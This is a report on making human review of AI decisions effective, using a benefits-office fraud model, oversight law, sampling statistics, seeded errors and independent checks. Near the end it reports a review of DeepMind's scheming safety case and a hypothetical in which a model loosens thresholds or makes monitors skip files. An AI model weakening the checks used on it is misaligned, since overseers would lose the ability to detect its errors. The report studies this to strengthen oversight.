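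Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, but on this point it requires only that the provider enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness may not help much, since wrong advice misled even the physicians with AI literacy training in the trial described earlier. Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

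The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. But the two people check only the matches that the system reports, so they have no chance to notice someone it failed to recognise.

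As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| Type of system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
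| Systems already in use that are intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefits office that introduces a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore have almost three more years to comply. A bank could keep using an older credit-scoring model indefinitely without complying, provided the design doesn't change significantly. The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

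### A reviewer does not make a system low-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example much like the benefits office. An AI system flags benefit applications for possible fraud, and a human case handler decides whether each flagged claim is fraudulent. The draft still treats the system as high-risk, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The provider can't avoid this classification just by requiring a person to take part.

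A company also can't easily avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the system up, because the European Commission would treat several AI components that together influence a decision as one system. An office that bought its fraud score from one vendor and its review form from another would probably still be using a high-risk system.

The draft is more lenient about summaries. A tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler can be exempt, provided the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But an office may buy such a tool so that staff don't have to read the reports. If they read only the summary, the tool does not qualify for the exemption.

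These guidelines are a consultation draft, and the European Commission acknowledges that they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the government can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which cases qualify.

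Whether a decision counts as human matters less in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the UK rules in force since 5 February 2026 replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

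The Act sets a much lower bar for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official who approves every recommendation unread has had that opportunity, though their involvement would probably not be meaningful under the ordinary test.

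The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, its draft guidance on the new rules, in March 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A law firm's summary, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, adds that reviewers must be able to change the outcome before it takes effect.

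Under the draft, designing a system also doesn't in itself count as meaningful involvement, because it happens before any real decision. By this reasoning, even if a manager at the benefits office thought hard about the cut-off score, that doesn't make the 9,500 automatic payments human decisions. *AI and recruitment*, by another law firm, Edwin Coe, calls tools that screen and rank job applicants "a textbook example" of automated decision-making. The firm expected the ICO to finalise the guidance later in 2026, before a statutory code of practice.

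The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations don't yet apply the idea consistently. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, warns that a "token gesture" is not enough and calls for a genuine review by competent people in good time. These standards are sensible, but an office could easily believe it meets them without knowing how many errors its reviewers miss.

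### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. Requiring it anyway gives governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, since a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame that person when something goes wrong.

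In the benefits office, the officer who signed the form would have to explain why an honest claimant lost a month's rent, even though a manager chose the model and the model wrote the summary. Green's objection is especially strong against rules like Article 22, where adding a reviewer can remove other protections. It is weaker against the AI Act's classification rules, because a fraud model is high-risk with or without a reviewer.

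A defender of oversight rules could reply that the law can require more than a person's presence. An inspector can check whether officers have access to the original documents, whether their decisions restore payments, and whether anyone has tested how many errors they catch. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the EU's AI Office can also order companies to give it access to certain AI systems and explain them, and it can impose fines. These powers mainly cover systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, so a benefits office would usually answer to a national authority.

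The reply is convincing for duties that an inspector can check, but it concedes much of Green's criticism. Green also wants evidence that oversight works, but earlier. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show that the proposed oversight is effective. The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes this as a move from human to institutional oversight, with democratic review and approval. That would be slower, and voters or councillors could also approve a bad system, but the agency would have to defend its choice of system before an officer could be blamed for it.

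### Who chooses the cases

The rules cover some of the six parts of a review much better than others:

| Part of the review | What the rules cover |
|---|---|
| Which cases the reviewer sees | The draft EU guidelines treat flagging claims for fraud as high-risk, but don't say who should choose the cases |
| What the reviewer must answer | Neither Article 14 nor the UK Act says who should write the questions |
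| What evidence comes with the case | Article 14 requires that overseers can interpret the output, and the draft guidelines exempt some summaries if staff also check the originals |
| Which answers are possible | Article 14 requires that overseers can reject or reverse an output |
| When and how quickly to answer | The ICO's draft expects involvement before the decision takes effect, but Article 14 sets no minimum time per case |
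| What happens to the answer | Article 26 requires that overseers have authority, and people can contest some automated decisions |

Article 14 might still affect how an office selects cases. Overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which is difficult for officers who see only the claims the model flags. A regulator could conclude that officers also need to see some unflagged claims. The provider could answer that its own accuracy tests serve that purpose, and Article 14 is worded too generally to settle the dispute.

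German tax law is more specific. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code lets tax offices use automated systems to decide which cases need closer examination. But the system must also select a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine in full, and officials must be able to pick further cases themselves. The section doesn't define how many random cases are sufficient.

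## Sampling outside the queue and planting known errors

The number of random checks an office needs depends on how rare the errors are and how sure it wants to be of finding one. A random sample of unreviewed cases can show what a triage queue leaves out, but not how many errors reviewers overlook in the cases they see. To measure that, an office can place known errors in reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch.

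### The elusion test

Lawyers already sample documents they haven't reviewed. In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers read only the highest-ranked ones. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of the unreviewed documents and counting the relevant ones.

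A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. Suppose lawyers find 10,000 relevant documents and leave a million unread, of which 1% are relevant. That is another 10,000 relevant documents, so the search found only half of the total.

A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Some lawyers use the same number in a stopping rule, under which they stop reading after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant one they have found. The rule doesn't involve drawing the sample, so it gives no estimate of how many relevant documents remain.

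*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses the promoters of such software of greatly exaggerating how accurately a sample can measure recall. It also criticises the idea that the software needs testing but keyword filters and manual review don't. A relevant document is just as lost if a keyword filter removes it before the ranking begins. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it paid all claims under £50 without scoring them, then sampled only the scored claims.

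### How many claims to check

If a share p of the unreviewed claims is bad, the chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

In the benefits office, the model missed 50 frauds among 9,500 unreviewed claims, so p is about 0.53% and n is about 570. (The formula treats the supply of claims as endless. With only 9,500 claims, about 550 checks would do.)

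If the checks find no bad claims, the office can still estimate how many there could be. With 95% confidence, the upper limit on p, the share of claims that are bad, is about 3/n, where n is the number of claims checked. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 clean checks, up to about 1% of the unreviewed claims, or 95, may still be bad.

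| Random checks | Staff time at half an hour each | Chance of finding none of the 50 frauds | Upper limit on frauds if staff find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 hours | 77% | 570 |
| 300 | 150 hours | 21% | 95 |
| 570 | 285 hours | 5% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 500 hours | 0.5% | 29 |

Checking 300 cases has a one-in-five chance of finding no fraud, and checking 570 takes longer than the 250 hours that staff spend on the whole queue. Even 570 checks give only a rough estimate. If they turn up three frauds, the best estimate is 50 frauds in the remainder, but anything from about 10 to about 145 is plausible, so the model's recall could be anywhere from 51% to 94%.

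If 10,000 claims arrive every month, the office can spread the checks over a year. Fifty a month add only a tenth to the staff time and total 600. Pooling the results makes sense only if the model and the kinds of fraud stay much the same, because a new version of the model may miss different claims.

Reviewing unflagged cases can do more to reduce errors than improving the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates checks of US food benefits. When staff reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, just 21 jurisdictions reached the target error rate, even with an AI that flagged every error it could in principle detect. When staff used a much weaker AI alongside ordinary review, 25 did.

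### Drawing the sample

The arithmetic works only if every unreviewed claim has the same chance of selection, so the AI system must not choose the sample. In the earlier example, all 50 missed frauds involved new private tenancies. If the office asks its model for "typical" low-risk claims and the model leaves out such claims, staff could check 3,000 claims, find nothing and conclude that at most ten frauds remain. Someone who doesn't run the model should draw the sample from the full list of payments with a random number generator.

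Staff should get the sampled claims unlabelled and mixed in with the queue. If a claim is labelled "audit", officers may read it more carefully than usual, and the result will be a poor measure of their ordinary work. The office also has to hide the risk scores, at least until the officer has decided, because officers may rush a claim that they know scored low. Officers need the original file, not the AI's summary. To avoid delaying honest claimants, the office can pay first and check afterwards.

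A simple random sample is inefficient when errors cluster. In stratified sampling, the office divides the claims into groups and samples each group separately. If it sorts the 9,500 claims into 15 groups by type and checks 20 from each, it still makes 300 checks. But 20 of them now come from the 250 unreviewed tenancy claims, a fifth of which are fraudulent. The chance of finding none of these frauds drops from 21% to about 1%.

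The office must then weight the results. Four frauds among the 20 tenancy claims checked suggest 50 among all 250. Dividing four by all 300 checks would suggest 127 frauds in the whole remainder. The other groups get fewer checks than before, and 20 clean checks in one of them are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%. The method also depends on choosing groups that separate the errors, which takes luck if nobody suspects tenancies.

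Stratifying is most useful when harm is rare but severe. Suppose 40 of the unreviewed claims come from people who have fled a violent partner, and an underpayment could force them to go back. A random sample of 300 has a 28% chance of including none of them. The office could check all 40 in 20 hours.

### Why people miss rare errors

A random sample of 300 claims will contain one or two frauds on average. The calculations so far assume that officers recognise them, but officers may miss them after reading 200 honest files. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in a 2005 study, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures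 and lists later replications with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards.

Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work. The 14 radiologists who read them had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one reader in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six.

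The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. But people probably try harder with real patients, so lower motivation in the clinic is an unlikely explanation.

People seem to miss rare targets mostly because they become less willing to answer "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals showed the effect about as much as novices. Small studies reported the largest changes, so publication bias may have inflated the average. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to wandering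 attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If that is right, shorter shifts might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

How often each type of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about checking luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the benefits office's queue, 30% of claims are fraudulent but only 2% involve tenancy fraud, so officers could be alert to undeclared jobs and still overlook invented tenants. Nearly all this research concerns images, so the size of the effect in written files is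 uncertain.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because a majority vote corrects an error only if most reviewers avoid it. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

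### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports try to counter the effect by making threats seem less rare. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictitious. Many countries require this. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who detect too few of the images, and these screeners must pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

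These fake threats are seeded errors, and they may improve detection as well as measure it. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Threats were common only in the fourth set, where the screeners detected more of them, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

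In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the seeds through the work instead. Students searched for a T among L shapes, and the T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 seeded trials to 250 ordinary ones raised the share of Ts they found in the ordinary trials, with almost no false alarms. In another experiment, they searched for either a T or an O, and seeding only Ts made them better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that this happened because the seeds drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the seeded target.

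If the same happens with benefit claims, planting claims with undeclared jobs would make officers better at finding undeclared jobs but no better at finding invented tenants. However, letters are much simpler than claims. A varied set of seeds might also make people more alert to fraud in general, which Becker and colleagues didn't test.

Caruso and colleagues found a stronger bias towards answering "nothing there" in experiments that gave feedback after every trial, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that answer. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, feedback came only after seeds, all of which contained a target, and it improved accuracy. An office should therefore show officers the seeds they missed, rather than tell them they were right each time they pass an honest claim.

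More seeds also mean more false alarms when the task is hard. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people who labelled blood cells for prizes on a medical website. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the ordinary images. When their share of the known-answer images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer of them but wrongly flagged more healthy cells. In the benefits office, a false alarm can stop an honest person's payment.

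Known answers can also be used to correct people's judgements afterwards. Epping and colleagues asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, used the known-answer images to estimate how much too low those probabilities were, and adjusted the rest of their answers. When few of the known-answer images showed cancerous cells, a yes-or-no vote of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The adjusted average of nine probabilities missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%, but few offices could get nine opinions on each claim.

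### Poor seeds

A planted error that looks fake measures people's ability to spot fakes, not real errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After adjusting for how they chose the images, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with bags.

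Screeners at that airport detected 88% of projected images. Even if they caught every unrealistic one, they would have caught about 82% of the others, so poor images can't explain most of their success. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, but the gap is a reason not to assume that screeners catch real weapons as often as they catch seeds.

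A realistic seed takes a lot of work to create in an office. Evans and colleagues had to invent names and patient numbers, attach plausible histories and keep the cases out of the official records. A planted benefit claim would need bank statements and a landlord, and the office would have to make sure it never paid the claim or reported anyone to the police.

Offices tend to plant the errors they already know about, so a good score shows that officers can find kinds of fraud the office has seen before. The score also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose officers catch 90% of arithmetic errors and 30% of omissions. If half the planted errors are of each kind, officers catch 60% of them. But if nine in ten real errors are omissions, officers catch only 36% of real errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten research papers. The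 systems all struggled with omissions and all missed the same seven errors, but nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

The AI that summarises the files can write hundreds of seeds in an afternoon, but if it has never treated an invented tenant as a risk, it probably won't invent one for the test. Officers who rely on its summaries may then catch nearly all its seeds but few of its real errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure this in software security that would also work in the office. The measure is the share of the model's own errors that reviewers miss, divided by the share they miss among errors from an independent source. If officers miss 60% of the model's errors and 20% of those written by experienced investigators, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would suggest that the reviewers' failures are independent of the model's.

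Ghanem has not yet tried the ratio on real data. A high value could also mean that the investigators wrote easy seeds. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and replacing them regularly, since anyone who learns them can prepare for them.

### What the staff time buys

Seeds take less time to review than a random sample, but someone has to write them. If each takes two hours to prepare, the costs compare like this:

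| | 300 random checks | 50 seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 150 hours | 100 hours to prepare, 25 to review |
| What the office can estimate | Errors outside the queue | The share of planted errors that officers catch |
| Can it reveal an unknown kind of error? | Yes, if an officer recognises it | No |
| What stays uncertain | How many errors the officers overlooked | How common real errors are, and whether the seeds resemble them |

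Fifty seeds give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If officers catch 35, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. For one officer who catches seven out of ten, the range is 35% to 93%, which is too wide to justify retraining or dismissing anyone. The Claude Code study estimated the average precisely, but it planted only one command per tester, which is too few to estimate an individual's catch rate.

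The two methods are more informative together. Suppose officers find three frauds in 570 random checks, which suggests there are 50 in the remainder. The office also plants frauds in claims that look as ordinary as the sampled ones, and officers catch 60% of them. The sample then probably contained about five frauds, of which officers found three. That raises the estimate for the remainder to 83 and lowers the model's estimated recall from 75% to 64%.

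The office can reuse a real fraud found in the sample as a seed the following year, with the names changed. Such a seed is useful because the model missed the original fraud and nobody had to imagine it. But if officers never recognise a certain kind of fraud, they won't find it however many random checks they do. The office would have to give some of the sampled files to people who look for different things, such as housing department investigators who know which landlords own which flats.

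## Keeping the reviewer's judgement separate from the AI's

A housing investigator may recognise an invented tenant that a benefits officer would miss, but perhaps not after reading an AI summary that treats the tenancy as genuine. Sampling and planted errors measure how many mistakes get through. An office can also change the review so that officers are less likely to make the same mistakes as the AI. Most of these changes take staff time, and there is little evidence for some of them.

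### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In judgement-first review, the officer records a decision before seeing the AI's. The officer reads the claim file with any AI score or recommendation hidden, chooses an answer and notes how sure they are. The software saves that answer, shows the AI's output and then prompts the officer for a final decision.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight had to make their own diagnoses before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the first group's answers and 65% of the second group's agreed with it.

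Going first didn't make the radiologists more accurate overall. They were right on 90% of findings, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. On findings where experts usually agree, those who went first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent with people who go first relying less on the AI, whether or not it is right.

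Those who answered first also changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, although they had disagreed with it far more often. They may have stopped thinking about an X-ray once they had answered. Both groups spent a little over three minutes per image on average.

Judgement-first review took longer in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Answering before seeing the AI's analysis added 57 seconds to cases that otherwise took about ten and a half minutes, which was not a statistically significant increase. The increase was 92 seconds, and significant, once the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The difference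 between the last two scores was not significant, but doctors who saw the analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

A small study of sleep specialists was more favourable. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight specialists to mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings. Their counts were more accurate when they used the AI to check their own work, but this took longer, and most preferred having its help from the start.

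The method an office uses to make people think before they accept an answer may not matter much. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such methods in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants had to find and replace the ingredient that added the most carbohydrates to a meal, with help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

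| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Decide first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three methods reduced over-reliance about equally, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. None of them raised overall accuracy, and when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The methods mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

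Reviewers who first answer on their own can still be swayed by the AI when they give their final answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' estimates from tissue images, the final estimate depended almost as much on the AI's figure as on the pathologist's own earlier one (weights of 0.44 and 0.55 respectively). Estimates moved towards the AI's figure whether or not that improved them, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

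The best reason for judgement-first review is therefore that it records officers' first answers. An office that keeps this record can count the errors that officers and the model share, as Amoei and colleagues proposed for hospitals. Among 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident. An office could use the confidence ratings to find cases where a confident officer disagreed with the AI, and investigate those first.

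The AI's answer also needs protection from the reviewer's influence. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the model often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it answered second, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first. The software should withhold the officer's answer from the model until the model has finished its own.

### Questions from people who don't run the system

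If the model that scores the claims also drafts the form, the office can instead ask other people to write the questions, such as a welfare adviser who knows how claimants lose money they are entitled to, or a housing investigator who knows how landlords invent tenants. Their form could begin with a blank box and the question "What is missing here?", before any fixed items draw the officer's attention elsewhere. Officers would also need the power to add items and to pull any claim for review, including those outside the queue.

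*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people outside Google DeepMind reviewed the company's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, DeepMind argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Each reviewer first read the argument alone and noted any concerns, without a checklist. The team then went through it step by step and drew up their own list of ways the model could cause harm.

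DeepMind had assumed that to cause severe harm, an AI would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. They also noticed that nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, measured essentially the same thing: whether the model recognised that it had to change a configuration file. A reviewer asked only for the number of tests would have answered 11 without reporting this overlap.

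The review took about four person-months. No second team worked from a checklist for comparison, so the review doesn't show how much the open start contributed. A benefits office could spend only a few hours a month on this. It should spend some of that time reading what officers write in the blank box, or they will soon stop filling it in.

### Original documents and a case for each side

Officers also need the bank statements themselves, because they can't tell from a summary what it leaves out. The closest evidence comes from *AI Knows Best?* (2025), in which people made decisions about tutoring with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI also gave written reasons, people followed its wrong suggestions more often. Highlighting passages in the original text had no clear effect on how often they did so.

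This suggests that an AI should point officers to the evidence instead of describing it to them. But highlighting also directs officers' attention, so they should regularly open a document that the AI did not highlight, even though reading more of the file takes longer.

Outside reviewers can face the same problem. Barrett and colleagues had to work mostly from what DeepMind had published. DeepMind's tests covered the language model, but a working system also has memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Barrett and colleagues drew their own diagram of 11 components because they had no account of how the real ones fitted together. They recommend that developers give reviewers a description of the whole system and the full test design, including the instructions and tools the model had.

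Even when a reviewer has the original file, one confident recommendation can make it hard to see the alternative, as in Anthropic's trial with analysts. An AI could instead write the strongest case for stopping a payment and the strongest case for continuing it. Both cases would be the same length, include page references and appear in random order.

Everett and colleagues tested something similar, a tool that set out where the doctor's analysis and the model's agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. Doctors who used it did better than doctors without AI. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors with an ordinary chatbot had not improved significantly. The comparison may have helped, but the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with AI.

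Presenting both sides doubles the reading and can make a clear case look doubtful. If a payslip proves that a claimant had an undeclared job, a well-written argument for the other side only wastes the officer's time or misleads them. An office could present both arguments only when the officer and the AI have reviewed a claim separately and disagree.

### Separate systems

A second AI model may be cheaper than a second person, but it may also make the same mistakes as the first model. In 1986, Knight and Leveson showed that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 test with 48 programs written by AI agents. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 shared failures, but the researchers found 429. Many came from a few weak points in the specification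 that all the agents had received. Two fraud models could likewise misread the same ambiguous rule about irregular wages, even if different companies built them.

Combining versions still helps. According to Ghanem, taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures in that experiment from about 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models on 224 problems, in which a majority vote of five programs gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

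Models from different companies may also be better at checking work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session.

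Changing the method can also reduce shared errors. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated requirements into formal specifications. When the two specifications in a pair used different formal languages, the rate at which they shared an error fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of problems and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

Ghanem argues that a different company name is weak evidence of independence, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public data and may be built on the same base model. Offices should measure how often two systems fail together, and again after every update. Ghanem prefers checks that don't use a learned model, where they exist. A simple program that compares declared wages with tax records won't share a language model's habits, though it can't detect an invented tenant.

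Separation also has to cover the tools used to check AI systems. Barrett and colleagues describe a circular dependence at Google DeepMind, which they say uses its models to help build the systems that test and monitor later models. A model could loosen a scoring threshold or make a monitor skip certain files, and the company would then check the next model with the weakened tool. They rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate but rising, and don't report that it has happened. They also describe a version without bad intent, in which staff rely on AI for so much of the work that they can no longer tell when a safety system has stopped working.

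A benefits office has the same problem if its fraud model's vendor also supplies the program that draws the random sample. Someone else could write and check the few lines of code needed to draw the sample, and that would be enough to separate it from the model. A second fraud model would cost far more, and staff would still have to decide which model was right when they disagreed.

### Time, skill and the authority to refuse

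These measures accomplish little if officers are rushed or can't act on what they find. An officer should be able to restore a payment the same day, and refusing the AI's recommendation should take no more paperwork than accepting it. The form should also have a "can't tell yet" option, so that the officer has time to phone the landlord.

People may not say "I don't know" even when they have that option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying that they didn't know. When the researchers paid them for accuracy, they asked for advice less, overrode it more and gave more accurate answers, but admitted uncertainty only somewhat more often. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no clear effect, so the design of the reward may matter. For example, paying officers only for the fraud they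 find would encourage false alarms.

Ghanem suggests pairing each condition for good oversight with something an office can measure. The office can check whether officers have enough time by comparing how long they spend on a claim with how long a competent person needs. It can check whether they use their authority by comparing how often they override the model with how often the model is wrong. If the model is wrong on 5% of claims and an officer approves 400 recommendations in a row, the officer has probably approved about 20 errors.

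Officers also need regular practice without AI to keep the skills they use to check it. Ghanem proposes scheduling such practice and testing how many planted errors officers catch without help, but reports no experiment on how much practice is enough. Work is slower on those days. Officers may not mind, since participants in the workshops run by Faas et al. enjoyed deciding borderline cases and wanted to discuss the work with colleagues.

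### The benefits office on the same budget

The benefits office now spends its 250 staff hours a month reviewing 500 claims from the queue. Here is one way to include all these measures without adding hours. It assumes that a check from the original documents takes the usual half hour, and that judgement-first review takes a fifth longer, slightly more than in Everett and colleagues' trial.

| Work | Claims a month | Hours |
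|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review of claims in the queue | 270 | 135 |
| Judgement-first review of claims picked at random from the queue | 100 | 60 |
| Random claims from outside the queue, without AI | 50 | 25 |
| Claims that officers choose themselves | 20 | 10 |
| Planted errors, including preparation | 4 | 10 |
| Second look at disagreements, with a case for each side | 20 | 5 |
| Outside advisers' work on the questions and officers' comments | – | 5 |
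| Total | | 250 |

In the 270 ordinary reviews, officers still start from the AI's summary, but it comes with links to the documents, and the open question is at the top of the form. The claims from outside the queue also give officers practice at reviewing without AI. A simple program that the fraud model's vendor did not write draws both random samples.

The office now reviews 370 claims from the queue instead of 500. In the earlier example, the top 300 claims contained 120 frauds and all 500 contained 150. If the other 30 frauds are spread evenly across the last 200 claims, the office will find about 130 frauds a month, 20 fewer than before. The random checks outside the queue will find only about four a year. The number of frauds found in the first year could therefore fall by more than 230.

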